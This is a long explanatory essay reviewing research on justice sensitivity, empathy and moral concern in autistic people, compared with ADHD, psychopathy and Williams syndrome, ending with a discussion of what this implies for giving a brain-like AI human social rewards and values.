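People taking the Justice Sensitivity Inventory rate 40 statements, ten for each of four viewpoints, from 0 ("not at all") to 5 ("exactly"), according to *Acute lorazepam administration does not significantly affect moral attitudes or judgments*, a drug trial that used it. If a manager gives one employee a bonus that a colleague earned, the colleague is the victim, the employee is the beneficiary, the manager is the perpetrator, and anyone else who hears about it is an observer.

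| Viewpoint | Sample item, paraphrased | Typical emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | I find it hard to bear when others take advantage of me | Anger |
| Observer | I find it hard to bear when someone takes advantage of other people | Indignation |
| Beneficiary | I feel guilty about being better off than others for no good reason | Guilt |
| Perpetrator | I find it hard to bear the feeling that I am taking advantage of someone | Guilt |

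The victim, observer and perpetrator items follow *Interrelations of Justice, Rejection, Provocation, and Moral Disgust Sensitivity*, and the emotions follow *Responses Toward Injustice Shaped by Justice Sensitivity*.

The viewpoint matters because people who are sensitive to injustice against themselves tend to behave differently from people who are sensitive to injustice against others. *Justice Sensitivity in Middle Childhood* reports that victim sensitivity goes with more aggressive and uncooperative behaviour, while observer and perpetrator sensitivity go with more helpful and cooperative behaviour. *An English-Language adaptation and validation of the Justice Sensitivity Short Scales* reports that victim sensitivity also tends to go with distrust and jealousy, while observer, beneficiary and perpetrator sensitivity tend to go with empathy and a sense of responsibility. Some researchers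 call victim sensitivity "egoistic", but that label is a bit unfair to people who have good reason to expect others to cheat them.

The four scores are positively correlated, so someone who is sensitive from one viewpoint is usually somewhat sensitive from the others. But a high total could come mainly from self-protection or mainly from concern for other people, and only a total that came mainly from concern for others would show that autistic people's moral concern is unusually strong.

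### What the ADHD studies found

Claims that neurodivergent people in general are more sensitive to injustice often rest on research into ADHD. Simply Psychology cites a survey of 1,235 Germans aged 10 to 19. Those with ADHD symptoms minded more than the others when people treated them unfairly (the victim viewpoint), but less when they treated other people unfairly (the perpetrator viewpoint). They were also more sensitive to rejection and said they noticed injustice more often. The survey did not cover the beneficiary viewpoint.

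An earlier pilot study had also found high justice sensitivity in adults with ADHD, but the pattern in the larger survey looks more like self-protection than a stronger sense of justice. An experiment using sharing games, with 29 young people with ADHD and 38 without, is consistent with this interpretation. The ADHD group's offers depended more on whether the other player could refuse, which suggests that strategy influenced their offers more than fairness did.

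We can't infer autistic people's scores from these results. Autistic adults have tended to be more generous than others to people they barely know, and those in the Brazilian experiment refused to profit from a bad cause. If anything, we might expect autistic people to score high as beneficiaries and perpetrators, the reverse of the ADHD pattern.

### What autistic people say

*I fit the category of the box* (2026) asked autistic women and gender-diverse people about the questionnaires that measure autistic traits. Participants thought the questionnaires should include questions about empathy and injustice. One of them, Emilia, called a sense of justice and fairness "such a fundamental part of being autistic". Participants often linked this sense to feeling other people's pain strongly, and described refusing to compromise over injustice even when they might lose friends or approval.

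In interviews described by Simply Psychology, 20 autistic adults in Australia spoke of a "passion for social justice" that often came from their own experience of injustice or bullying. Seeing an injustice and doing nothing about it troubled them.

These accounts mostly describe injustice from the observer's viewpoint, and they are good evidence that some autistic people care intensely about injustice to others. They can't show that autistic people care more than everyone else, because the interviewers didn't ask a non-autistic group the same questions. Many non-autistic people would also say they can't stand unfairness. People who volunteer for autism research may also be unusually interested in autistic people's rights.

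Empathy is doubtful as a general explanation for sensitivity to injustice in autistic people. A meta-analysis of 51 studies, cited by Simply Psychology, found lower empathic concern in autistic people on average, although the participants in *I fit the category of the box* said that empathy varies widely among autistic people. A sense of justice may not need unusual empathy. In research on the general population, *…And justice for all* found that justice sensitivity mattered more than empathy for environmentally friendly behaviour.

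### Moral distress and moral injury

Al-Attar and Worthington (2024), in *Moral distress and moral injury in the context of autism*, try to explain what clinicians see. They place reactions to wrongdoing on a continuum. Moral frustration is the mildest, such as annoyance at a government for doing too little about climate change. Moral distress is more personal and can bring anxiety, sadness or lost sleep. Moral injury is the most severe. It can follow an act that violates a person's moral code, or a betrayal by someone they trusted when the stakes were high, and it may permanently change how they see themselves and other people. These categories have no sharp boundaries, and repeated distress may build up into an injury.

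Al-Attar and Worthington suggest that five features of autism could make moral distress more likely. Imagine that an autistic woman sees a colleague park in a disabled bay without a permit:

1. She has a strong need for order, so a broken rule bothers her in itself.
2. She applies rules rigidly, and "only for two minutes" doesn't count as an exception.
3. She tends to think about things repetitively, so she is still replaying the scene on Thursday.
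4. She finds intentions hard to read, and doesn't guess that he was rushing to help somebody who had collapsed.
5. She concentrates on details and finds it hard to switch between rules, which makes it difficult to weigh this one against the rest of the situation.

If this is right, her distress could be frequent, intense and long-lasting without any unusual concern for disabled drivers. Much of the distress could also be about herself. Al-Attar and Worthington describe autistic people who anxiously search their own behaviour for mistakes, and suggest that masking can feel like breaking their commitment to honesty. This might appear as high perpetrator sensitivity on the inventory.

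These are all clinical hypotheses, and they apply only to autistic people without an intellectual disability. Al-Attar and Worthington did not measure moral distress. They cite research in which autistic people were more likely than others to hold themselves to very high standards, to think that people who fall short deserve harsh punishment, and to dwell on anger. But those findings don't show that injustice upsets autistic people more than other things do. Clinicians also mostly meet people distressed enough to need help, which makes it hard to judge how common the problem is.

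### Evidence from behaviour

The experiment on moral foundations in Canadian children is sometimes cited as evidence of justice sensitivity, because the autistic children more often wanted to punish harmless breaches of social norms. The result is less secure than the large raw gap suggests. When the researchers analysed all the stories together and adjusted for IQ and alexithymia, the odds of recommending punishment were about six times as high for autistic children as for the others, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 33 times. *Moral Foundations Theory Among Autistic and Neurotypical Children* calls this only a trend, because it was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Children's judgements of how bad an act was were a better predictor of whether they recommended punishment than autism was.

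More importantly, eating soup with a fork isn't unjust, because nobody loses anything by it. A child who wants it punished is upset about a broken rule. The stories about unfairness, such as one in which a child takes all the cookies, are more relevant. Autistic children gave these an average badness score of 13.2 out of 20, compared with 10.4 for the other children. The gap of about 0.6 standard deviations was the largest for any of the five moral foundations, but it wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). With only 48 children, it could be chance or a real difference that the study was too small to confirm, so it is worth testing in a larger study.

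Autistic people don't seem to react more strongly than others to unfairness directed at themselves. People with high victim sensitivity should readily reject low offers in the ultimatum game, yet several studies have found that autistic people accept more of them. Simply Psychology describes an experiment in which 31 autistic children and teenagers refused fewer unfair shares than non-autistic children did. Autistic adults' slightly lower envy also fits badly with high victim sensitivity, which tends to go with jealousy. However, accepting an unfair offer doesn't rule out anger, since someone may accept one sticker out of eight because they want a sticker and still be furious about the split.

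Some evidence shows how autistic people react when others are the victims. A Dutch study of bullying, also described by Simply Psychology, compared 260 autistic teenagers with 743 typically developing ones. Autistic boys were more often defenders of bullied classmates than other boys, but also more often outsiders. Autistic girls were more often victims. The autistic and typically developing teenagers mostly went to different kinds of school, which may have had different amounts of bullying, so autism may not explain the differences. Still, defending a classmate is risky, and it is closer to what autistic people describe than anything in the sharing games. Autistic employees were also more willing to say in a survey that they would report wrongdoing, which fits those descriptions but doesn't show that they would actually report it.

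### Five explanations

Suppose that autistic people do react more strongly to injustice. There are at least five possible reasons, and they predict different results.

| Explanation | Expected scores on the inventory | What else we would see |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper concern for fairness | High from all four viewpoints | Objections to an unfair rule even when everyone follows it |
| Distress at broken rules | High when the injustice breaks a rule, whoever suffers | Strong reactions to harmless breaches |
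| Repeated unfair treatment | Highest as a victim, perhaps high as an observer | Higher scores in people who have suffered more bullying |
| Co-occurring ADHD | High as a victim, low as a perpetrator | Little difference in autistic people without ADHD |
| Strong emotion in general | High from all four viewpoints | Equally strong reactions to bad luck |

**Unfair treatment** is common among autistic people. Simply Psychology cites a meta-analysis of 34 studies in which 44% of them had been victims of bullying or other mistreatment. It calls unfair treatment the best-supported explanation, although no study has linked such experiences to justice sensitivity in autistic people. Autistic people also seem to see the world as less fair than others do. In a survey of 588 people, the 60 with a formal autism diagnosis believed less strongly than the rest that people generally get what they deserve,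 by about 0.73 standard deviations. How fair they thought their own lives had been seemed to explain part of the difference. But believing that the world is unfair is different from being upset by it, and in the general population justice sensitivity is fairly independent of belief in a just world.

It is also unclear how mistreatment affects a person's values. It might make them quicker to defend themselves, or quicker to defend anyone in the same position, as the Australian interviewees described.

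**ADHD** could account for some of the reports because so many autistic people have it. Al-Attar and Worthington cite an estimate of 50–70%, and even in the Canadian experiment 32% of the autistic children had an ADHD diagnosis, compared with none of the other children. If half of autistic people have ADHD and it raises victim sensitivity, the average for autistic people will rise by about half of ADHD's effect, even if autism itself has no effect. But ADHD is a poor explanation for autistic people's accounts of being unable to bear injustice to *others*, or for their refusal to profit from a bad cause.

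**Strong emotion** is the hardest explanation to separate from a deeper concern for fairness, because both predict high scores throughout the inventory. Some items measure how upset people get and how often thoughts of injustice intrude, so a person who dwells on everything will probably score high. In Patil and colleagues' study of sacrificial dilemmas, even the practical problems aroused more emotion in autistic adults than in others. However, *Justice Sensitivity in Middle Childhood* reports that justice sensitivity overlaps with neuroticism, anger and rejection sensitivity but is separable from them, so researchers can measure those traits and adjust for them. They would also need to measure alexithymia, which could lower autistic people's scores.

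### A study that could tell them apart

The first step is to give the full inventory to four groups: autistic people with ADHD, autistic people without it, non-autistic people with ADHD, and people with neither. If autistic people without ADHD scored no higher than people with neither, autism alone would not explain the reports, whereas high scores as observers, beneficiaries and perpetrators would rule out ADHD as the explanation.

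Researchers can separate concern for fairness from concern for rules by using stories in which the two conflict. In one, a teacher follows her rule that only children in the front row get cake. In another, she breaks that rule and gives everyone an equal slice. People who care most about fairness should object to the first story, while people distressed by broken rules should be more bothered by the second. In a third story, the cake falls on the floor and nobody gets any. Someone who is as upset by this as by the unfair rule probably has strong emotions in general.

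Establishing the effect of mistreatment would take longer. Adults who remember more bullying might score higher on justice sensitivity because bullying made them sensitive to injustice, or because sensitive people notice and remember more bullying. To tell these apart, researchers would have to measure justice sensitivity early in childhood and then follow the same children through school.

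## What produces moral concern when social reward differs?

If autistic people's concern about harm and injustice does not come from social reward of the usual strength, philosophers have discussed what else might produce it. Their discussion is part of an older dispute between followers of David Hume, who think morality rests on sympathy, and followers of Immanuel Kant, who think it rests on reason. For Kant, an action has moral worth only if the person does it out of duty, on a principle they could want everyone to follow.

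### Reason or feeling?

Kennett sides with Kant. Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, sets out her argument before criticising it:

1. Psychopaths lack empathy and are indifferent to morality.
2. Autistic people also lack empathy, but they care about morality.
3. So a lack of empathy can't explain the psychopath's indifference.
4. What autistic people have and psychopaths lack is "reverence for reason", a concern to work out what they ought to do and then do it.

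Kennett's examples come from two well-known autistic people. Temple Grandin, a scientist, described a mental library of "videos" of how people behave, which she replays to predict what someone will do. Jim Sinclair, a writer, once met a person who was sobbing too hard to answer questions. Sinclair could tell that the person was upset and that there must be some way to help, and eventually worked out that they needed to be touched. Kennett thinks Sinclair acted from a concern to do the right thing, whatever that turned out to be.

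Bollard replies that Sinclair might have had a motive other than duty, such as wanting to do whatever people normally do when someone cries, or compassion and a wish to comfort the person. Only a sense of duty would support Kennett. We could rule out the wish to fit in if Sinclair had helped while everyone else in the room ignored the crying. Duty and compassion are harder to tell apart, because both would lead Sinclair to help. Grandin's videos explain how she finds out what people feel, but not why she wants to know.

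Bollard also denies that the two groups share a lack of empathy. Kennett treats affective empathy as a result of imagining oneself in another person's position, so anyone who struggles to do this should also lack the feeling. But Grandin was deeply affected when the neurologist Oliver Sacks told her about a young man's terrible self-inflicted injury, even though she hadn't noticed that Sacks was tired and thirsty after his long journey to visit her. Sinclair describes the difficulty as "not understanding rather than not caring".

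Bollard describes an experiment by Sigman and colleagues that fits Sinclair's account. Parents playing with their children pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely than others to notice, but those who noticed reacted emotionally and offered comfort as often as the other children.

Bollard accepts that reason matters and thinks affective empathy supports it by helping people notice situations that call for moral thought. For example, a man who feels nothing when his neighbour struggles with heavy bags may have a good principle about helping people but never think to apply it.

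### A desire for order

In 2008, the philosopher Victoria McGeer agreed with Kennett that empathy doesn't explain autistic people's moral concern, but thought the explanation was still emotional. According to Miller's review of *Moral Psychology, Volume 3*, which contains her paper, McGeer argues that many autistic people need order to manage a confusing environment, so they look for clear principles behind whatever rules they find and care about keeping them. On this view, they reason carefully about rules because they want order, which makes their psychology closer to Hume's account than Kant's.

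McGeer suggests that moral concern in general has three emotional sources: compassion for others, concern with social position and structure, and concern with "cosmic" structure, or one's place in the larger order of things. People can be moral in different ways because these sources develop differently from person to person.

Kennett replied that a concern for cosmic order might just be the rational wish to understand what we are doing. Heidi Maibom objected that concern with social structure alone could explain the love of order, and that it's unclear how a concern with the cosmos would lead anyone to act morally.

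The disagreement between Kennett and McGeer is hard to settle by observing behaviour, since both expect an autistic person who thinks hard about rules and sticks to them. They disagree about whether reasoning can motivate someone when it serves no desire they already have. Byrnes's theory favours McGeer because, in that theory, every desire ultimately depends on a reward, and an innate liking for order could be that reward.

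But a liking for order can't be the whole explanation. Someone who only wanted rules kept should stop minding an act once the person in charge allows it, yet the autistic children in Leslie and colleagues' experiment still condemned hair-pulling after the teacher had permitted it. A liking for order also doesn't explain why the children in Sigman's experiment comforted their parents when the hammer came down, since no rule had been broken.

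### Is following rules the same as moral concern?

Frédérique de Vignemont and Uta Frith, replying to McGeer, set out the problem as four claims that can't all be true:

- Empathy is the only source of morality.
- People without empathy should therefore have no morality.
- Autistic people lack empathy.
- Autistic people have a sense of morality.

Kennett and McGeer reject the claim that empathy is the only source of moral concern. According to Miller, de Vignemont and Frith instead question the two claims about autistic people. Some autistic people may be able to empathise, and some may follow moral rules without distinguishing them from conventions, so "don't hit" would be the same kind of rule as "don't wear pyjamas to school".

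That doubt is reasonable for anyone who merely gives the right answers. But experiments mostly found that autistic children, including those with limited language, distinguish moral rules from conventional ones much as other children do. The doubt is stronger for adults who treat harmless but disgusting acts as seriously as moral violations, though even they may care about the victims of the moral violations.

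De Vignemont and Frith also distinguish two ways of thinking about another person in *Autism, Morality and Empathy*. In an egocentric stance, we think of the person in relation to ourselves ("he's angry with me"), while in an allocentric stance, we think of them independently of ourselves ("he's angry because his train was cancelled"). If autistic people find it hard to connect the two stances, they might react strongly to a friend's tears and hold firm principles about human suffering, but have trouble using their reactions to guide their principles, or their principles to guide their reactions.

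#### What autistic writers say about their motives

Most of the philosophers relied on a few striking passages from autistic writers. In *Moral Agency, Rules, and Temporality*, Coelho, Bonatti and colleagues (2022) systematically reviewed ten autobiographies and concluded that feeling, not reason, leads autistic people to act morally. All ten writers described compassion, and all described affective empathy leading to moral action.

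The writers also seemed to follow rules in a way that doesn't fit Kant's ethics. Nine of the ten used rules as techniques for getting by. Gunilla Gerland's teacher suspected her of cheating because her spelling was too good, so she made between one and three deliberate mistakes in each test. Seven had trouble generalising rules. Donna Williams was lectured for writing graffiti on Parliament House and agreed never to do it again. Ten minutes later she was caught writing different graffiti on a school wall, which she didn't think was the same thing.

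This is weaker evidence against Kennett than it looks. Gerland's rule was about handling a suspicious teacher, which isn't a moral matter. Williams read a prohibition very narrowly, but she could still have thought that nobody should write on Parliament House. Another of the writers, Edgar Schneider, questioned his family's values when they seemed illogical and eventually became a Catholic, which sounds quite like reverence for reason.

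Coelho and colleagues also conclude that autistic people may accept "I should not steal" but have difficulty with "people should not steal". That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the autistic children who wanted other people punished for eating soup with a fork.

The ten writers' agreement about compassion is weaker evidence than it seems, because Coelho and colleagues chose the books partly for mentioning topics such as empathy, moral agency and rules. The writers also may not be representative, since eight are women and all ten could write a book about their inner lives. Still, their accounts make it hard to argue that autistic people in general act morally without feeling for others.

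### How much affective empathy do autistic people have?

The answer matters outside philosophy too. Critical Neurodiversity (2020) describes how the philosopher Barnbaum argued that autistic people lack moral capacity altogether and fall outside the moral community. The essay objects that the evidence for an empathy deficit is shaky and rests on ableist assumptions.

The evidence on affective empathy is inconsistent. *Empathy Impairment in Individuals With Autism Spectrum Conditions From a Multidimensional Perspective* (Song, Nie and colleagues, 2019) pooled 51 studies covering 2,095 autistic people because earlier findings had conflicted. *Relationships between Affect Recognition, Empathy, Alexithymia, and Co-Occurring Conditions in Autism* cites some studies in which autistic people had more affective empathy than non-autistic people, particularly personal distress, and others in which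 they had the same amount or less. Studies may need to measure distress and concern separately.

Questionnaire results suggest a bigger loss than Bollard allowed for. In *Empathy and Autism*, autistic people reported much less cognitive empathy than non-autistic people (*g* = −1.08, where *g* is almost the same as *d*). They also reported sharing other people's emotions less, with a larger gap for positive emotions (−1.03) than for negative ones (−0.51). Affective empathy varied more among autistic people than among others. Even if the spread had been equal, a gap of 0.51 would leave about three in ten autistic people sharing negative emotions more than the average non-autistic person does.

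Sympathy Reward has a pleasant half and an unpleasant half, and these results suggest that autistic people may have lost more of the pleasant half. Their typical scores for care would then be some evidence that care depends more on being bothered by other people's pain than on enjoying their happiness. However, *Affective and cognitive empathy in adolescents with autism spectrum disorder* found the reverse on a different test, with autistic teenagers sharing positive emotions about as much as other teenagers but negative emotions less.

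Less empathy may also be part of a generally weaker emotional response. *Impairment of affective and cognitive empathy in high functioning autism* compared 34 autistic people with 33 others, who read short descriptions of emotional situations. Participants rated how they would feel in each situation, how a friend or stranger would feel, and how they would feel about it happening to that person. Autistic participants scored lower on all three, and their weaker reactions when imagining themselves in the situations statistically accounted for their lower empathy. So a man who expects to be only mildly upset at losing his own job may be only mildly upset when his friend loses hers, without caring less about her than about himself.

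#### How much does alexithymia explain?

According to the alexithymia hypothesis, low empathy in autism is due to alexithymia, a difficulty identifying one's own emotions that makes it hard to share other people's. About half of autistic people have alexithymia, compared with about 5–10% of the general population. *Emotional language processing in autism spectrum disorders* describes research by Bird and colleagues in which autistic people without alexithymia had typical empathic responses, while those with alexithymia had clearly reduced ones. *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress* cites other studies in which the gap between autistic and non-autistic people disappeared after researchers adjusted for alexithymia.

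Other results conflict with this. *Empathic Accuracy and Cognitive and Affective Empathy in Young Adults* found that autistic people with more alexithymia did not report significantly less empathic concern, and concluded that alexithymia didn't explain the lower empathy it had found. But the correlation was −0.33 in a group of about 30 people, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.62 to 0.05, a range that includes a strong link. *Alexithymia and Autistic Traits as Contributing Factors to Empathy Difficulties* (Speyer, Brown and colleagues, 2021) found that alexithymia predicted children's empathy better than autistic traits did, but only 5 of the 64 children were autistic.

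By a rough calculation, alexithymia may explain most of autistic people's reduced response to distress, but probably not all of their lower empathy. This assumes that half of autistic people and 5–10% of others have alexithymia, and that autism itself has no effect on empathy. To produce the gap of 0.51 in sharing negative emotions, alexithymia would have to lower this kind of empathy by about 1.1 to 1.3 standard deviations, which is a large but plausible effect. To produce the gap of 1.03 in sharing positive emotions, it would have to lower it by about 2.3 to 2.6 standard deviations, which is much less plausible.

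Some of the apparent loss may also come from underreporting, since a person with alexithymia might have the usual amount of Sympathy Reward but be unable to put it into words.

Kennett's claim that autistic people lack empathy is therefore wrong as a general description, but Bollard's claim that their affective empathy is largely intact overstates the average. Many seem to have ordinary levels of affective empathy, and a large minority may have much less. Kennett's argument could still be right about that minority if they turn out to be as conscientious as everyone else.

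### Psychopathy

Psychopathy looks like the reverse of what Sinclair described. People with high levels of it usually know what others feel but respond less to their distress. Bollard cites an experiment in which 25 psychopaths understood the mental states of characters in stories as well as 25 other people did. In other research, psychopaths had unusually weak bodily responses to distressed faces and voices.

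Clinicians usually diagnose psychopathy with a checklist that covers both emotional features, such as a lack of remorse, and conduct, such as impulsiveness and early crime. Because bad behaviour counts towards the diagnosis, it isn't independent evidence of what happens when concern for others is missing. Psychopathic traits also vary by degree in the general population, and we can't tell from a high score what a particular person will do.

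Moral judgment is a better test because it isn't on the checklist. James Blair, who later tested autistic children, reported in 1995 that psychopathic offenders had trouble distinguishing moral wrongs from breaches of convention. The study, which *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* calls influential, seemed to show that people need to respond to distress to learn what makes hitting different from talking in class. But the offenders erred by treating conventions as if they were as binding as moral rules, which people hoping for release might do to look reformed.

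In 2012, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl asked prison inmates to pick out the acts on a list that most people would consider wrong even without a rule against them. They told the inmates how many such acts there were, so that inmates couldn't make themselves look good by condemning everything. Inmates' total scores on a psychopathy checklist didn't predict how well they did, although scores on some parts of it did. A 2018 meta-analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld found only small links between psychopathy and moral judgment. So people with a weak response to distress can apparently learn what others consider wrong.

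Psychopathy is more clearly related to what people say they would do. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* gave 102 students ten moral dilemmas and asked whether an action was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits, especially emotional ones, were more willing to sacrifice someone for the greater good, but they didn't find it more acceptable. These are students' answers to hypothetical questions, but we would expect this gap between knowing and caring if Sympathy Reward mainly affects motivation.

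*Beyond Trolleyology* reviews research using dilemmas that vary both the consequences of an action and whether a moral norm forbids it. People with more psychopathic traits consistently gave less weight to norms, unlike the autistic people who held to a rule more firmly than others did. In several samples, but not in others, people with more psychopathic traits also gave less weight to consequences. Their willingness to sacrifice someone therefore doesn't seem to come from greater concern for the people they would save.

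The effects may also depend on the kind of distress. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, psychopathy was more closely related to people's judgments about frightening others than about physically hurting them. This may be because someone who hardly feels fear doesn't see what is bad about causing it. Consistent with this, the link was partly explained by how people thought they themselves would feel in response to a frightening remark, though the evidence was borderline (*p* = 0.044).

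None of this evidence isolates the effect of Sympathy Reward. Bollard describes psychopaths as having shallow emotions of many kinds, including grief and joy, and as poor at setting realistic goals or considering consequences. Kennett could say that those failures of reasoning explain their indifference to morality. *Rational, emotional, or both* adds that different parts of psychopathy affect moral decisions in opposite ways, so results for "psychopathy" as a whole mix several effects. Researchers have also rarely measured whether people with psychopathy enjoy approval less, which we would need to know before attributing their indifference to a loss of sympathy alone.

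### Williams syndrome

People with Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, are usually very keen on social contact, even with strangers. Most have a mild to moderate intellectual disability and difficulty understanding what others believe. If social motivation produces moral concern, people with the syndrome should be unusually generous and fair.

Foti and colleagues tested this in *The role of social motivation in sharing and fairness*. The sharing task included 17 people with Williams syndrome (average age 22) and 20 typically developing children of about the same mental age, around six. Each participant had six candies and could put some in a box for someone the experimenter would see later. They did this once on their own initiative, then twice more after watching an adult share. One adult gave away five of six candies, and the other gave away one. The experimenter turned away while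 participants decided.

People with Williams syndrome and typically developing children gave similar amounts before seeing an adult share. Afterwards, the Williams group gave more than before, while the typically developing children gave less. After seeing the generous adult, 29% of the Williams group gave away more than half of their candies, compared with 10% of the typically developing children.

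Foti and colleagues conclude that people with Williams syndrome can learn to be more generous by watching others. But the Williams group also gave more after watching the *selfish* adult, and the amounts they gave after the two adults didn't differ significantly, so they weren't copying what they saw. Perhaps they saw even a gift of one candy as kind, or became more generous because they enjoyed the adult's company. They may also have grown more generous with practice, since the first round always came before the demonstrations. The difference between the groups after the generous adult wasn't significant either (*p* = 0.09).

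On different days from the sharing task, 14 people with Williams syndrome and 17 typically developing children did a fairness task. The experimenter placed candies on two trays, one for the participant and one for a puppet. The participant could accept by pulling a green handle, which gave each of them their candies, or reject by pulling a red one, which left both with none. Both groups rejected one candy for themselves and four for the puppet more often than they rejected an equal offer. The researchers had expected people with Williams syndrome to accept this offer, since accepting was the friendly thing to do. When they had four candies and the puppet had one, both groups usually accepted.

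So very sociable people can object to getting less than someone else but not to getting more, as many six-year-olds do. Wanting company doesn't seem to be enough to produce the kind of fairness that requires giving something up. The samples were too small to rule out moderate differences, though, and people may not feel much sympathy for a puppet.

Williams syndrome doesn't separate the social rewards any better than psychopathy does, because people with the condition may well have strong Sympathy Reward as well as a strong wish for company. Parents describe them as highly empathic, and in an earlier experiment children with Williams syndrome comforted an adult with a hurt knee more than other children did.

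### Four routes to moral concern

These disputes suggest at least four ways a person could come to care about morality. Each leads to a different prediction about a person who had only one of Byrnes's two rewards.

| Route | Without Sympathy Reward | Without Approval Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Shared feeling | Other people's suffering would matter less, even when the person could see it | Concern for suffering would stay, including in private |
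| Explicit rules | Conduct would stay ordinary where a rule applies, but the person would miss needs that no rule covers | Little change, if the person still wanted to do what was right |
| Liking for order | Broken rules would bother the person as much as ever, whoever got hurt | The person would object to broken rules even when that made them unpopular |
| Teaching and culture | The person would still pick up local values, because approval would make them worth learning | Values would be harder to teach, except with other rewards and punishments |

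**Shared feeling** as an explanation fits the autobiographies and the children who comforted their parents. It also fits the evidence on psychopathy, at least for what people say they would do. It explains fairness between strangers less well, because there may be no suffering to share.

**Explicit rules** could explain why some autistic people refuse money from a bad cause, however much is offered, or judge a theft harshly even when it would save a life. On Byrnes's theory, though, rules produce moral concern only in combination with some reward, which might be pride, sympathy for the people the rule protects, or a **liking for order**. A liking for order would also explain the strong reactions to harmless breaches of convention.

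**Teaching and culture** may explain more than the philosophers allowed. Foti and colleagues note that autistic people, people with Williams syndrome and typically developing children all give away similar amounts in the basic sharing task. These groups differ greatly in how much they want company, so the simplest explanation is that they have all learned roughly how much one is supposed to give. But this doesn't explain well why some autistic people act differently from those around them, such as by giving more to strangers.

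The routes surely combine. A boy of four may feel awful when he makes his sister cry, hear from his mother that hitting is wrong, and come to like being someone who doesn't hit. At thirty he may hardly think about his sister's tears and may avoid hurting people mainly because of the rule. Losing Sympathy Reward at that age might then change little, at least at first, but if he had never had it, he might never have come to care about the rule. Comparing adults with different conditions can't show which of these happened.

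### Does Sympathy Reward matter more than Approval Reward?

Comparing autistic people with people who have psychopathic traits weakly suggests that concern about others' suffering depends more on responding to their distress than on social reward. Many autistic people still respond to distress, and as a group they value care as much as others do, even though being watched has little effect on how much they give. People with psychopathic traits respond less to distress and are more willing to harm someone in a dilemma, even though they know what others would think of it.

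Approval could still matter a lot, because many autistic people seem to feel disapproval keenly, and approval may have supported their care for others all along. For other values, such as loyalty and respect for authority, approval may also matter more than sympathy does.

A proper test would need people who have one reward and not the other. Autistic people with alexithymia are a good group in which to look for low Sympathy Reward, provided that researchers measure their bodily responses to others' distress as well as asking what they feel. Only some of them will fear disapproval. If those who respond little to distress still give up money in private to spare a stranger pain, whether or not they fear disapproval, then neither reward is as necessary as Byrnes's theory implies.

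## What can be inferred about minds with other rewards?

Byrnes made his remark about autism in the comments under Jacob Steinhardt's *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022), a blog post about future machine learning systems. The commenters were arguing over how strange a future AI's goals could be. One thought AI would end up with roughly human goals, because any capable learner needs much the same basic drives. Byrnes thought human drives are more peculiar than that, and that an AI could be very capable without them.

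### How many innate reactions does morality need?

Byrnes claimed that fairness, justice, guilt, pride, revenge, affection and generosity all grow from reactions that the genome builds in. His clearest example is revenge, which people seek because they feel an intense desire for it, not because they worked out earlier in life that it would be useful. Some pursue it even when it ruins everything else they want.

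The other commenter thought that learning could produce most of this list from a few ingredients, mainly curiosity, a drive to gain influence over the world, anger and empathy. Guilt would be the regret of someone who has empathy, and revenge would be planning while angry. A sense of injustice would come from anger combined with theory of mind. Even the desire for status could be learned, as a child discovers how much depends on what other people think.

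Both accepted that some of the machinery is innate but disagreed about how much. Jacob Cannell, who also writes about AI and the brain, has defended a view similar to the other commenter's. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes guesses that Cannell expects about five separate innate social reactions, while Byrnes expects about 30, though neither number comes from a count of anything in the brain.

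If there are 30 separate reactions, a person could easily have a few that are weak while the rest are typical. If there are only five, weak empathy should reduce guilt, generosity and affection together. Autistic adults value care as much as other people do but sometimes value loyalty and authority slightly less. This uneven pattern fits Byrnes's view a little better, but the simpler theory can also explain it, because someone who finds it hard to influence what others think may never learn to care much about rank.

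### Competence without typical social drives

Byrnes brought up autism to show that an AI could invent a better solar cell without any drive for revenge or fairness. He wrote that social drives vary hugely between neurotypical people, sociopaths and autistic people, yet all three groups include smart people who can achieve difficult goals.

That claim is about competence and doesn't imply that the three groups have similar values. Byrnes almost certainly didn't mean that they do, since he also wrote that high-functioning sociopaths often understand honour very well without finding it motivating. He worried that an AI could be just as clever and just as unmoved by honour. The case for value robustness uses the same example to support a more hopeful conclusion that Byrnes didn't draw.

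He was also inconsistent about the size of the variation, calling it "huge" but later describing people's innate drives as "modestly-heterogeneous", again citing psychopaths and autistic people. The measured differences in autistic people's social reward are closer to modest, so autism is rather weak evidence even for his own point. An autistic engineer who has most of the usual social drives doesn't show that an engineer could do without them.

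### Changing the reward or changing the upbringing

In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes considers giving human social drives to a "brain-like" artificial general intelligence (AGI). This is a hypothetical AI that would learn in the way a brain does, from rewards that its programmers choose. He proposes that suitable innate drives combined with suitable life experience would give it good values. Either ingredient could differ from the human one:

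| | Human upbringing | Different upbringing |
|---|---|---|
| **Typical human reward** | Most people | An AI with human social rewards |
| **Altered reward** | Autistic people, to the extent that their reward differs | An AI with other rewards |

Research on autism compares the two groups in the left-hand column. But anyone who hopes to give an AI human values by giving it human rewards needs to know about the top row, where the reward stays the same and the upbringing changes.

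If autistic people have ordinary values because parents, teachers and books taught them, then their values are robust to a change in their own reward. This explanation makes autism the best example of robustness, but it also weakens the hope that human rewards alone would be enough for the AI, which wouldn't have that upbringing. If autistic people instead have ordinary values because their Sympathy Reward is intact, that is more encouraging for the AI, because the values would come from the reward. But autism would then no longer be an example of values surviving without that reward.

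Reward and upbringing could also make up for each other. A child with weak Sympathy Reward might learn kindness from patient parents, while a child with strong Sympathy Reward might stay kind despite neglectful ones. In that case, we could infer little from autistic people's values about a mind that lacked both the reward and the upbringing.

Byrnes cites the extreme cases of wolves and chimpanzees raised from birth in loving human homes, which often ended with someone losing a limb. These animals had very different innate drives from ours, so a human upbringing can't produce human values in just any mind. But their brains also differ from ours in many other ways, so we can't attribute the whole result to reward.

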